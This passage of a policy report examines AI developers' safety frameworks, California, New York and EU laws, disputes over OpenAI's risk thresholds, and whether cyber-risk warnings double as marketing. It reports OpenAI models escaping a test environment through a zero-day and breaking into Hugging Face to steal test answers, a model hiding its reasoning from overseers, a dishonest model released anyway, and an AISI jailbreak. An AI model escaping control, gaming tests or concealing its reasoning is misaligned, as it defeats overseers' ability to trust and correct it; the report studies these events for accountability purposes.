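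The promise to publish was easier to verify. For major releases, OpenAI promises to report the scope of its tests, the results in each risk area and its reasons for going ahead. For any model beyond High, it also promises to report the safeguards. It may redact or summarise this material. Its promise of outside testing is much weaker, since it applies only if OpenAI thinks a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

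### Laws that turn the promises into duties

OpenAI adopted its framework voluntarily. In January 2026 California began to enforce such documents under its *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. The law's main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that took in over $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards and uses outside assessors, but the state does not prescribe the thresholds or the safeguards.

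When such a company releases a new model, it must publish, in a system card or elsewhere, summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The company may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally, normally every three months, and reports of serious incidents within 15 days, but state law exempts both from public records requests. This is a large exception for a warning like the one about Astra, because OpenAI's duties at the Critical level begin while a model is still inside the company. An analysis by the California Legislature lists the confidentiality of internal assessments among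 the changes made to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, and forbids large developers to misstate their compliance with their own frameworks. On its face the ban covers exaggeration as well as concealment, so a company that invented a danger to attract attention could be breaking the law. But the ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, and a prosecutor would find it very hard to prove that a statement such as "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" was false.

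The law's definition of catastrophic risk limits the ban further. It covers only a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. That threshold is far lower than the one in OpenAI's own definition of severe harm, but a cyberattack counts only if the model conducts it with no meaningful human oversight. The law therefore applies more readily to a claim that Astra can attack unaided than to a claim about how much a model helps human hackers.

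The duty to report incidents is also narrow, and might not cover even the Hugging Face break-in. A developer must report an incident if someone is killed or injured because the developer lost control of a model or an intruder gained access to its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It must also report an incident if a catastrophic risk materialises, or if a model deceives the developer to get around its controls. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

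Because so much stays confidential, employees are an important source of information. SB 53 protects those who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation or a serious danger to the public to the attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern but was not yet in force in December 2026. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Legislators amended it to bring it closer to SB 53, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), repeats California's ban on misleading statements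 almost word for word.

New York is stricter in several ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation. Large developers must also register with the office, name their main owners and pay a share of its costs.

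The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give a safety framework to the EU's AI Office, and the code's safety and security chapter also requires a report on each model. The public gets less information than officials do, because the chapter obliges signatories to publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

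| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Framework; summaries of risk assessments at release | Same, with a more detailed framework | Summaries where necessary |
| Officials only | Internal-use risk summaries; incident reports | Same | Full framework and model reports; incident reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
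| December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

The European penalty is the only one in the table that grows with the company's revenue. For a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue, 3% is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. In both states only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so a hospital or a watchdog group that spots a broken promise has to persuade the attorney general to act.

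### Federal pressure on the state laws

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to the law firm DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the federal government needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to displace SB 53.

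In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws but proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks developers' safety policies. In June two House members, one from each party, published a draft that would suspend state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Senate negotiators wanted a stronger replacement for state laws. A September draft would override those laws but place a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

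The state laws remained in place in early December. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected this patchwork to outlast November's midterm elections and considered a federal standard possible. California's SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. A weak federal statute that preempted SB 53 could therefore remove the main American penalty for ignoring a published framework.

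Meanwhile the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was using its existing power over unfair and deceptive business practices. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). The subpoenas reportedly covered safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models.

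A subpoena lets investigators compare a company's public statements with its internal records, which readers of a system card cannot do. It is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project alleged the release lacked one of the safeguards that OpenAI's framework requires at that level. If the allegation is true, OpenAI broke a commitment that SB 53 legally required it to keep.

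The missing safeguard was protection against misalignment, such as a model deceiving staff or sabotaging research. At the High level, the framework requires this protection before OpenAI uses a model on a large scale internally. OpenAI replied that the requirement applies only if the model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The company said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

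OpenAI had explained its interpretation of its framework in a note in the model's system card, where it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify its intended meaning in later versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, thought the wording was clear.

OpenAI's interpretation is possible because the framework mentions long-range autonomy where it explains the danger of a High model, and attaches a report on misalignment safeguards to its separate entry on long-range autonomy. But the list of safeguards required for a High model does not include long-range autonomy as a condition, and a reader who wanted to know what OpenAI had promised would look there first. On the wording alone, the Midas Project has the better case.

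OpenAI's factual claim was also weakly supported. The company admitted that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a test of how well models work at a computer's command line. In the same system card, it reported that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had seen the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. That result suggests that the model's capacity for long-range autonomy was an open question, although what the framework means by the term is closer to conducting a whole attack unaided than to long hours of analysis.

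OpenAI could not rule out that the model was High in cybersecurity, so it applied the safeguards against misuse. It could not properly measure the model's autonomy either, but in that case it treated the lack of evidence as a reason to omit the extra safeguards. It also acknowledged that it reviewed internal use of the model only after the fact, and that this would not satisfy the misalignment requirement if the requirement applied.

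The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nolan returned to the dispute in July without mentioning any enforcement. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a disagreement before a model is released. Even a successful case might have cost OpenAI little, since $1 million is about 1/730,000 of the $730 billion valuation Gallagher gives for the company.

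The complaint made OpenAI defend its conduct in public but did not delay the release. Critics could make their case largely because OpenAI had published its framework and system card, including the admissions that hurt it. The card also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to build a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on many different requests. The jailbreak worked within 200 attempts on 78% of a set of forbidden cyber requests. OpenAI nevertheless judged the remaining risk acceptable, partly because it expected such jailbreaks to be hard to find.

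### Who decides that a model has reached the threshold

The dispute in July was over whether two OpenAI models should be labelled Critical. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped from a test environment through a zero-day and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that Calvin thought the unreleased model looked "awfully like" a Critical one and asked whether OpenAI would have suitable safeguards before it went on. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, also believed that a plain reading of the framework put the models at that level.

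The zero-day condition for Critical fit the incident poorly because it requires exploits for many hardened systems. Johnston noted that it also refers to exploits of all severity levels, and that a more serious flaw, such as one giving control of an operating system's core, might be necessary. The whole-attack condition fit better. It requires a new strategy against a hardened target, given only a general goal, and these models had tried several routes into another company's systems over a weekend to pass a test. OpenAI could still have argued that Hugging Face was not hardened enough or that the methods were not new.

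OpenAI made neither argument. When Nolan asked whether the models met the Critical standard, a spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said that if the incident did not cross the Critical threshold, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked.

Neither of the models that broke into Hugging Face had been designated Critical by 1 September. The first model to which OpenAI gave that label was a different one, Astra. OpenAI may have had good technical reasons for this. But its promise to halt development takes effect only when the company itself finds that a model is Critical, so it can avoid that duty for as long as it does not make the finding.

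The break-in also weakened OpenAI's defence from February. Models that reportedly worked on their own for days seemed to have the long-range autonomy that GPT-5.3-Codex was supposed to lack. Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were this time. OpenAI did add such safeguards for Astra, including monitors that check the model's reasoning and stop unauthorised actions.

### How definite the promises are

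Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how much developers' frameworks commit them to. They graded the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies and analyses risks, what it does to reduce them and who oversees the decisions. The researchers explained each of the 780 scores and quoted the text they relied on.

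Anthropic came first with 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so developers could have promised much more using only existing practices.

The frameworks were weakest in areas that affect whether a published risk level can bind a company. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most qualified major steps, like pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and many left it unclear who had the final say. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks work better for companies' own planning than for outsiders trying to hold them to account. They added that it was legally unclear what would count as a violation under SB 53.

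These scores measure what companies' frameworks say, and a company can behave better or worse than its framework requires. The researchers checked whether each commitment was present but did not judge its quality. They acknowledge that their standard is demanding for such a young industry, and it follows a scheme that one of them, Siméon Campos, had helped to write. A company that scores 18% has made few firm promises that others can check its behaviour against, but the score does not show that the company is unsafe.

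### Promises that the company can rewrite

Anthropic received its top score before February 2026, when it withdrew its best-known promise. That promise, part of its main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was to pause if a model reached a certain capability before the matching safeguards were ready. The withdrawal supports the main objection to relying on published levels, which is that a company can usually rewrite its own promises.

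Anthropic gave competition as its reason. In the new policy, quoted by Axios, it argued that one developer pausing while others carried on without strong safeguards "could result in a world that is less safe". Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason, which Gallagher quotes. He said that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. His reason is more troubling for supporters of binding promises, because a strict promise burdens a company that issues a warning and so gives it a motive not to find that a model has crossed the risk threshold.

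California's SB 53 does not prevent such a retreat. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Johnston told Nolan that the law requires little more than that a company choose its own safety plan and be honest about it. The justification requirement still helps somewhat, because Stelling and colleagues had found that companies sometimes weakened commitments without explaining why.

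A developer can also choose which of its promises the law will enforce. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which contains its two cyber tiers. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. If that is right, Anthropic could announce that a model had reached the upper cyber tier without incurring any specific legal duty to restrict it. Gallagher writes for a group that campaigns against such practices, but the difference matters to readers of Anthropic's cyber warnings because the law did not enforce the Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the company's more detailed promises.

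OpenAI wrote an exception into its Preparedness Framework in advance, allowing it to lower its safeguards in a risk area if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the danger to the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would achieve less. It must first rigorously confirm the release. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

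These conditions make the clause more transparent than a quiet revision would be. The last one is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it cannot prevent a gradual decline. If several developers had similar clauses, each could lower its safeguards towards those of the least careful company while staying slightly above them. OpenAI itself also decides whether the conditions hold. In its ordinary review of safeguards, OpenAI already considers the risk from other companies' models, and for that review the framework does not separately require it to tell the public how much difference this made.

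OpenAI did not invoke the clause for Astra and relied on its judgement that the safeguards were sufficient. If a rival had released a similar model with weaker safeguards that week, OpenAI could have argued for reducing its own.

Gallagher lists cases at other companies too. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, on the grounds that the limit did not apply to coding models. Google promised new safety evaluations for updates that materially improved performance. When it released a much stronger version of its Deep Think reasoning mode in February 2026, it first pointed to evaluations of an earlier model, then said it had conducted additional ones. Neither case involved a cyber risk level, but in both the company decided what its own rule covered.

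Gallagher would prefer a system like financial accounting, where an independent board writes the standards that companies must meet and a federal regulator oversees the board. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy whom she cites, sees an advantage in California's looser approach, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to set the best standards in law. Gallagher agrees that legislators should not write technical rules but objects to letting companies write them. An independent board would make it harder for companies to rewrite their promises, though it would still need people who could tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

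OpenAI has one commitment that it did not write alone. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed it to restructure as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, they obtained 20 concessions. According to the advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026), the most important requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security. A director who voted to relax a safeguard because a delay was costing sales would seem to breach that duty, but a director who argued that a safer company had to stay ahead of its rivals would be much harder to fault.

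## The case that warnings serve as advertising and lobbying

Sceptics think that the pursuit of sales shapes the warnings as well as how firmly companies keep their promises. A developer that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers and investors that the model is very powerful. Most people cannot check that claim by trying the model, as buyers usually can with an advertised product, because the developer has withheld it. The remedy that the developer then offers to the people it has alarmed is often the same model.

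A company can use warnings to advertise and lobby without lying, by publishing its most impressive exploits, leaving out the failed attempts and choosing the most alarming of several accurate descriptions. When OpenAI presented its evidence on Astra, for instance, it did not say how many attempts the successes had taken.

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview got more attention than most advertising does. Within days, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell had called the heads of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and other large banks to a meeting about it, according to American Banker's *Experts throw cold water on Anthropic's new AI model*. Goldman's chief executive then told analysts that the bank was accelerating its investment in cyber defence. Shares in cybersecurity firms had already fallen in March, when Fortune reported that Anthropic was testing the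 model, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026). Some investors apparently concluded from this news of a security risk that the model would compete with those firms' products.

### Altman's charge and OpenAI's own warnings

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over Mythos in a podcast interview published on 21 April (Core Memory, *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, 2026). Nine days later he wrote on X that OpenAI would soon roll out its own model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to "critical cyber defenders" (Neowin, *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense*, 2026). Someone familiar with that model told Axios that it was roughly on par with Mythos (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026). OpenAI published its notice about Astra on 7 August, and when it released Astra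 in September, it limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group.

These dates make Altman look inconsistent, but he may still have been right about Anthropic. A company can fairly criticise a rival and later do the same thing, and both companies' warnings could be marketing. OpenAI also changed course less than the dates suggest, since it had published its own forecast of High cyber capability in December 2025. The two companies also restricted their models differently. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public entirely, whereas OpenAI sold a general version of GPT-5.5 with stricter guardrails and restricted access to the more permissive version. Altman could therefore object to Anthropic's approach and defend OpenAI's without contradicting himself.

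His remark is still poor evidence about Mythos, because OpenAI stood to gain if customers took Anthropic's claims less seriously. It was about to launch GPT-5.5, which came out about two weeks before OpenAI's 7 May post, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*.

### What other critics objected to

NewsX reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, wrote "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion" on X on 9 April. This differs from Altman's accusation of deliberate marketing, because people who delude themselves believe what they say and would issue the same warning if they had nothing to sell. LeCun has a commercial interest of his own. His startup AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in March on the thesis that large language models are a dead end, and The Next Web has cautioned that he is not a neutral observer of the companies that sell them.

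LeCun was replying to Aisle, a cybersecurity firm that had tested small, cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on the flaws Anthropic had showcased. According to American Banker, these models "recovered much of the same analysis". Aisle's founder, Stanislav Fort, concluded that the advantage in AI security lies in the system built around a model rather than in the model itself. Aisle sells security, so this conclusion serves its commercial interests.

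Aisle's result is weaker than it sounds, because analysing a flaw that somebody has already found is much easier than finding it in a large program. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, called the smaller model just as good but noted that it needs more scaffolding from the user. An unskilled attacker probably could not supply it. If Aisle is right, though, Anthropic exaggerated how unusual Mythos was, and the danger is more widespread than Anthropic suggested, since nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

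Other critics made narrower complaints. Alex Stamos, a security expert at the startup Corridor, called Anthropic's framing a "marketing schtick" and compared it to the Manhattan Project announcing the atomic bomb in a cute cartoon. He was ridiculing the presentation more than disputing the capability. The investor Ramez Naam disputed the capability itself, calling Mythos a fairly normal release that advanced what models can do without "bending the curve". Later research gives Naam some support. Within a month, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had nearly matched Mythos in UK government tests.

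Many practitioners took the announcement seriously. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, expected the time for finding and fixing flaws to fall from months or years to hours or less. Jake Scheetz of the security firm NetSPI thought this was a rare case of defenders getting a capability well before attackers, and that it would be a shame to waste it by "either panicking or shrugging".

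The Astra warning drew less criticism of this kind. TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra* quotes five security executives, and only Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio came close to making this criticism. He thought OpenAI's monitoring of the model's own behaviour was new, but summed up the rest as OpenAI having a more capable model than before. Patricia Titus of Abnormal AI praised OpenAI for restricting Astra's cyber functions.

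The sharpest critic there, Oleksandr Yaremchuk of Manifold Security, accused OpenAI of being too reassuring because it called Astra its most aligned model even though Astra had hidden its reasoning in most of the cases tested. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, stressed that OpenAI had warned about the model and then released it anyway. These critics mostly accept that Astra is dangerous but doubt that OpenAI has acted on its own warning, which is nearly the opposite of accusing it of hype.

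### What the companies sell

According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, OpenAI regards sales of defensive security work as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer, Dali Rajic. Rajic came from the cybersecurity software business. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reported a forecast by the research firm Gartner that spending on AI cybersecurity would rise from $25.9 billion in 2025 to $51.3 billion in 2026.

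OpenAI and Anthropic have made several offers at about the same time as a warning. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) and *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) give the terms of the two later offers.

| Warning | Offer | Interval | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | Project Glasswing | Same day | Up to $100 million in credits, then paid use |
| Open letter on cyber defence, 27 August | Agreement with the US government, extended to state, local and tribal governments | 14 days | No licence fee and half-price usage until the end of 2028 |
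| Astra designated Critical, 1 September | Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | 2 days | $1 billion, mainly in subsidised access, for use within six months |

Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for selling cyber capabilities to vetted defenders. Its Blue level covers common defensive work, and its Red level gives approved organisations specialised models for tasks such as simulating attacks. Some 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval by September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced the $1 billion commitment before an audience of 300 security leaders at the company's headquarters, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). OpenAI released Astra the same day.

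OpenAI's $1 billion commitment is credit against its own products, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. That is less generous than a cash gift of the same size, because list prices include a margin and credits normally cost the seller less than their face value. A water utility that builds its security work around Daybreak may also find it hard to leave when the subsidy ends. But OpenAI is aiming the credits at water systems, local governments and small banks, which have little to spend and are not obvious targets for a purely commercial campaign. It had earlier offered up to $1 million in free help to states and utilities after attacks on US water systems.

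The government agreement is easier to connect to the warnings, because OpenAI cited the open letter and Brockman's essay *The Defender's Window* when it announced the deal. Verified government bodies get Daybreak Blue at half price but pay the standard price for Daybreak Red. The agreement made about 23 million public employees eligible for OpenAI's tools.

Anthropic has similar interests. Its June announcement expanding Project Glasswing also promoted its code-scanning product, Claude Security. 9to5Mac (2026) noted that the expansion came one day after Anthropic announced its plan to list on the stock market. Investors had just valued the company at close to $1 trillion, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic boosts Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in 15 countries* (2026). A company about to sell shares has an obvious reason to want people to think its technology is unmatched, though the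 timing does not prove motive.

Some partners that lend these programmes credibility also profit from them. Anthropic offered Glasswing participants Mythos Preview through the cloud services of three launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks joined both Glasswing and Daybreak, according to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*. A security vendor that endorses these programmes is therefore partly endorsing something it uses in its own business.

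OpenAI has also used almost the same kind of evidence to warn about its models and to sell them. In September it cited Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system as reasons to call the model Critical. In November it launched GPT-6 Cyber, its fourth security model of the year, and announced that researchers had used it to find 81 unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and to build working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux's core software. Shao describes the launch as part of a push to sell security tools to businesses. The findings may be accurate, but they show that a company can turn a report of danger into a sales pitch with few changes.

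### The GPT-2 precedent

Some critics compared the Mythos announcement to OpenAI's launch of the language model GPT-2 in 2019, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos Moment*. In February of that year, OpenAI published only a small version of GPT-2. It withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), because it feared people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam and abuse. It then released larger versions in stages. In August two computer science graduates published their own model of the same size, and in November OpenAI released the full GPT-2, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

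Sceptics can fairly cite this as a case where a developer withheld a model and the feared harm did not occur. The delay may have helped a little by giving researchers time to study how to detect machine-written text. But it is hard to argue that the delay averted a disaster, because an equivalent model was available three months before OpenAI released its own.

The comparison with Mythos has limits. OpenAI's fear about GPT-2 was a prediction about how people would behave, whereas a software maintainer who receives a working exploit can run it to see whether it works. In 2019, OpenAI also sold neither a product based on GPT-2 nor protection against it. The episode is therefore better evidence that developers can misjudge a danger, as LeCun alleges, than that they invent dangers to sell a remedy.

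### The claim that warnings are lobbying

A company could exaggerate risks to win customers without wanting any new law, so the accusation of lobbying needs separate evidence. Critics who make this accusation argue that frightened lawmakers will write rules that large developers, but not their smaller rivals, can afford to follow. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading companies turn regulation to their own advantage.

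In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on X of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. The next month, after Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its models, LeCun wrote that the people raising the alarm wanted open-source models regulated out of existence.

Open-weight developers have reason to worry about regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic can vet their users, watch for misuse and cut people off, because customers reach the models through services the companies control. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot do this for copies running on other people's computers. If a law required such controls for every model above a certain level of cyber capability, OpenAI and Anthropic could comply by doing what they already do, while open-weight releases above that level might become illegal.

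Such a law could also bring them customers. Forlini reports that Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to deal with the break-in by OpenAI's agents because Anthropic's models refused to help. A company that loses business because of its safeguards has a commercial reason to want them imposed on everyone, even if it also believes in them.

The companies' requests fit this theory only in part. In proposals to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI recommended that the government consider banning models from DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight developer, and similar companies. A ban would have removed competitors directly. But OpenAI also asked for relief from state AI laws, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to burden rivals with regulation. Anthropic asked the White House that month for tighter export controls on chips and for government testing of models. In September 2025 it endorsed California's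 SB 53, whose main duties apply to large developers such as Anthropic but not to most of its smaller rivals.

All of these requests came before the warnings of 2026. In the open letter of August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the other signatories asked governments to pay for cyber defence at services that cannot afford it. Many of the signatories sell cyber defence, so they could benefit from that spending without new restrictions on rivals. So far there is better evidence that warnings have helped companies win government business than that they have produced favourable rules.

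Government restrictions have hurt a company that issued warnings. In June, US export controls barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its models, while OpenAI was free to release an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) found no explanation for the difference. LeCun sided with Anthropic and compared the restrictions to a ban on the printing press, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). If Anthropic hoped its warnings would bring favourable rules, it miscalculated badly, though it is unclear how much the warnings contributed to the government's decision.

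Lawmakers also have their own reasons to act. Members of Congress were pushing for an "AI Kill Switch" bill when OpenAI published its notice about Astra. But *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu, put this push in the context of security incidents involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It would be odd for companies to stage such embarrassing failures to win friendly regulation.

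### Whether a self-serving warning can be true

Developers can accept most of the commercial facts and still defend their warnings. If Mythos finds flaws that other tools miss, defenders need access to it, and Anthropic has to supply that access. Anthropic would have much the same sales programme whether its warning was accurate or inflated, so outsiders cannot use the programme to judge the warning. They need other evidence, such as the finding in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* that reports of serious flaws at 21 notable organisations rose far above their 2025 level in April and May.

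Developers can also point to ways the warnings hurt their business. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. OpenAI delayed Astra and warned customers that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, even work not directly connected to cybersecurity, a drawback software companies do not usually advertise.

These drawbacks are real but hard to weigh against the publicity. A delay of a few weeks might have hurt OpenAI less than the attention helped it, and the company attributed part of the delay to the Hugging Face break-in.

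OpenAI's decision to hold back training runs is better evidence that it took the danger seriously. The pauses slowed work on future models, and few customers would have noticed if the company had carried on. On 1 September, with Astra almost ready for release, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. But the break-in also prompted the pauses, so they are stronger evidence that OpenAI feared losing control of its models than that it believed every part of its cyber warning.

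## The case for relying on government testing instead

OpenAI's pauses in training hint at how seriously the company took its own warning, but guessing at motives is an indirect way to find out what a model can do. Many people would rather have a government body test the model and report what it finds. They think a company should not assess its own product, particularly when reporting strong cyber capabilities can help it sell security software and reporting weak ones can spare it a delay.

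A public tester could also give every developer's model the same tasks, which would make their results comparable even though OpenAI's Critical and Anthropic's Tier 2 describe different abilities. If anyone can download a model, the tester does not need its developer's help. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in this way. Senator Ted Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, praised CAISI for publishing the security weaknesses it found in them.

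Government staff also know things about foreign hackers that they cannot share with most companies, so they can judge whether an attack would be new to a hostile state or only new to the model's developer. This matters when a capability threshold depends on the word "novel". Voters can punish a government that tests carelessly, but the public has no say in who sits on the internal group that assesses OpenAI's models.

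The largest developers accept part of this argument. OpenAI proposed making a stronger CAISI the government's main institution for evaluating advanced models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The same plan would write several states' AI laws into federal law and then stop states from making their own, so OpenAI would get something in return. Anthropic went further and supported mandatory tests and a government power to block dangerous models, according to Gao (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

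### How AISI tests a model

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. It is a research organisation inside a government department, not a regulator, so it depends on developers for access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside assessors in general usually get access to non-public models through individual contracts drawn up by the developer. The public rarely sees the terms, and the developer can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes.

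Testers must then decide which version of the model to test and whether to leave its safeguards on. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which also covers the older GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI tested without safeguards and warned that the results do not reflect the models' performance in public use. AISI also tests the safeguards themselves, as when it built a jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex.

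In its trials of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, AISI gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. Such a trial shows what a model can do for someone who wants to carry out an attack, but not whether the model would start one unprompted, which was the worry after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Testing starts with capture-the-flag tasks, which AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* sorts into four levels of difficulty: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. A model's output varies between attempts, so AISI runs the tasks several times (five for recent models, ten for older ones) and reports the average success rate at each level. AISI has results on the two easier levels for models going back to November 2022, so it can compare a new model with more than three years of earlier models from several companies, a longer comparison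 than any developer's system card offers.

Each attempt has a token budget, which caps the amount of text the model can process. AISI allows up to 2.5 million tokens on the two easier levels, 50 million on the two harder ones and 100 million on its simulated networks. AISI found that models were still making progress on the simulated networks when they reached that limit, and it expected them to get further with more tokens.

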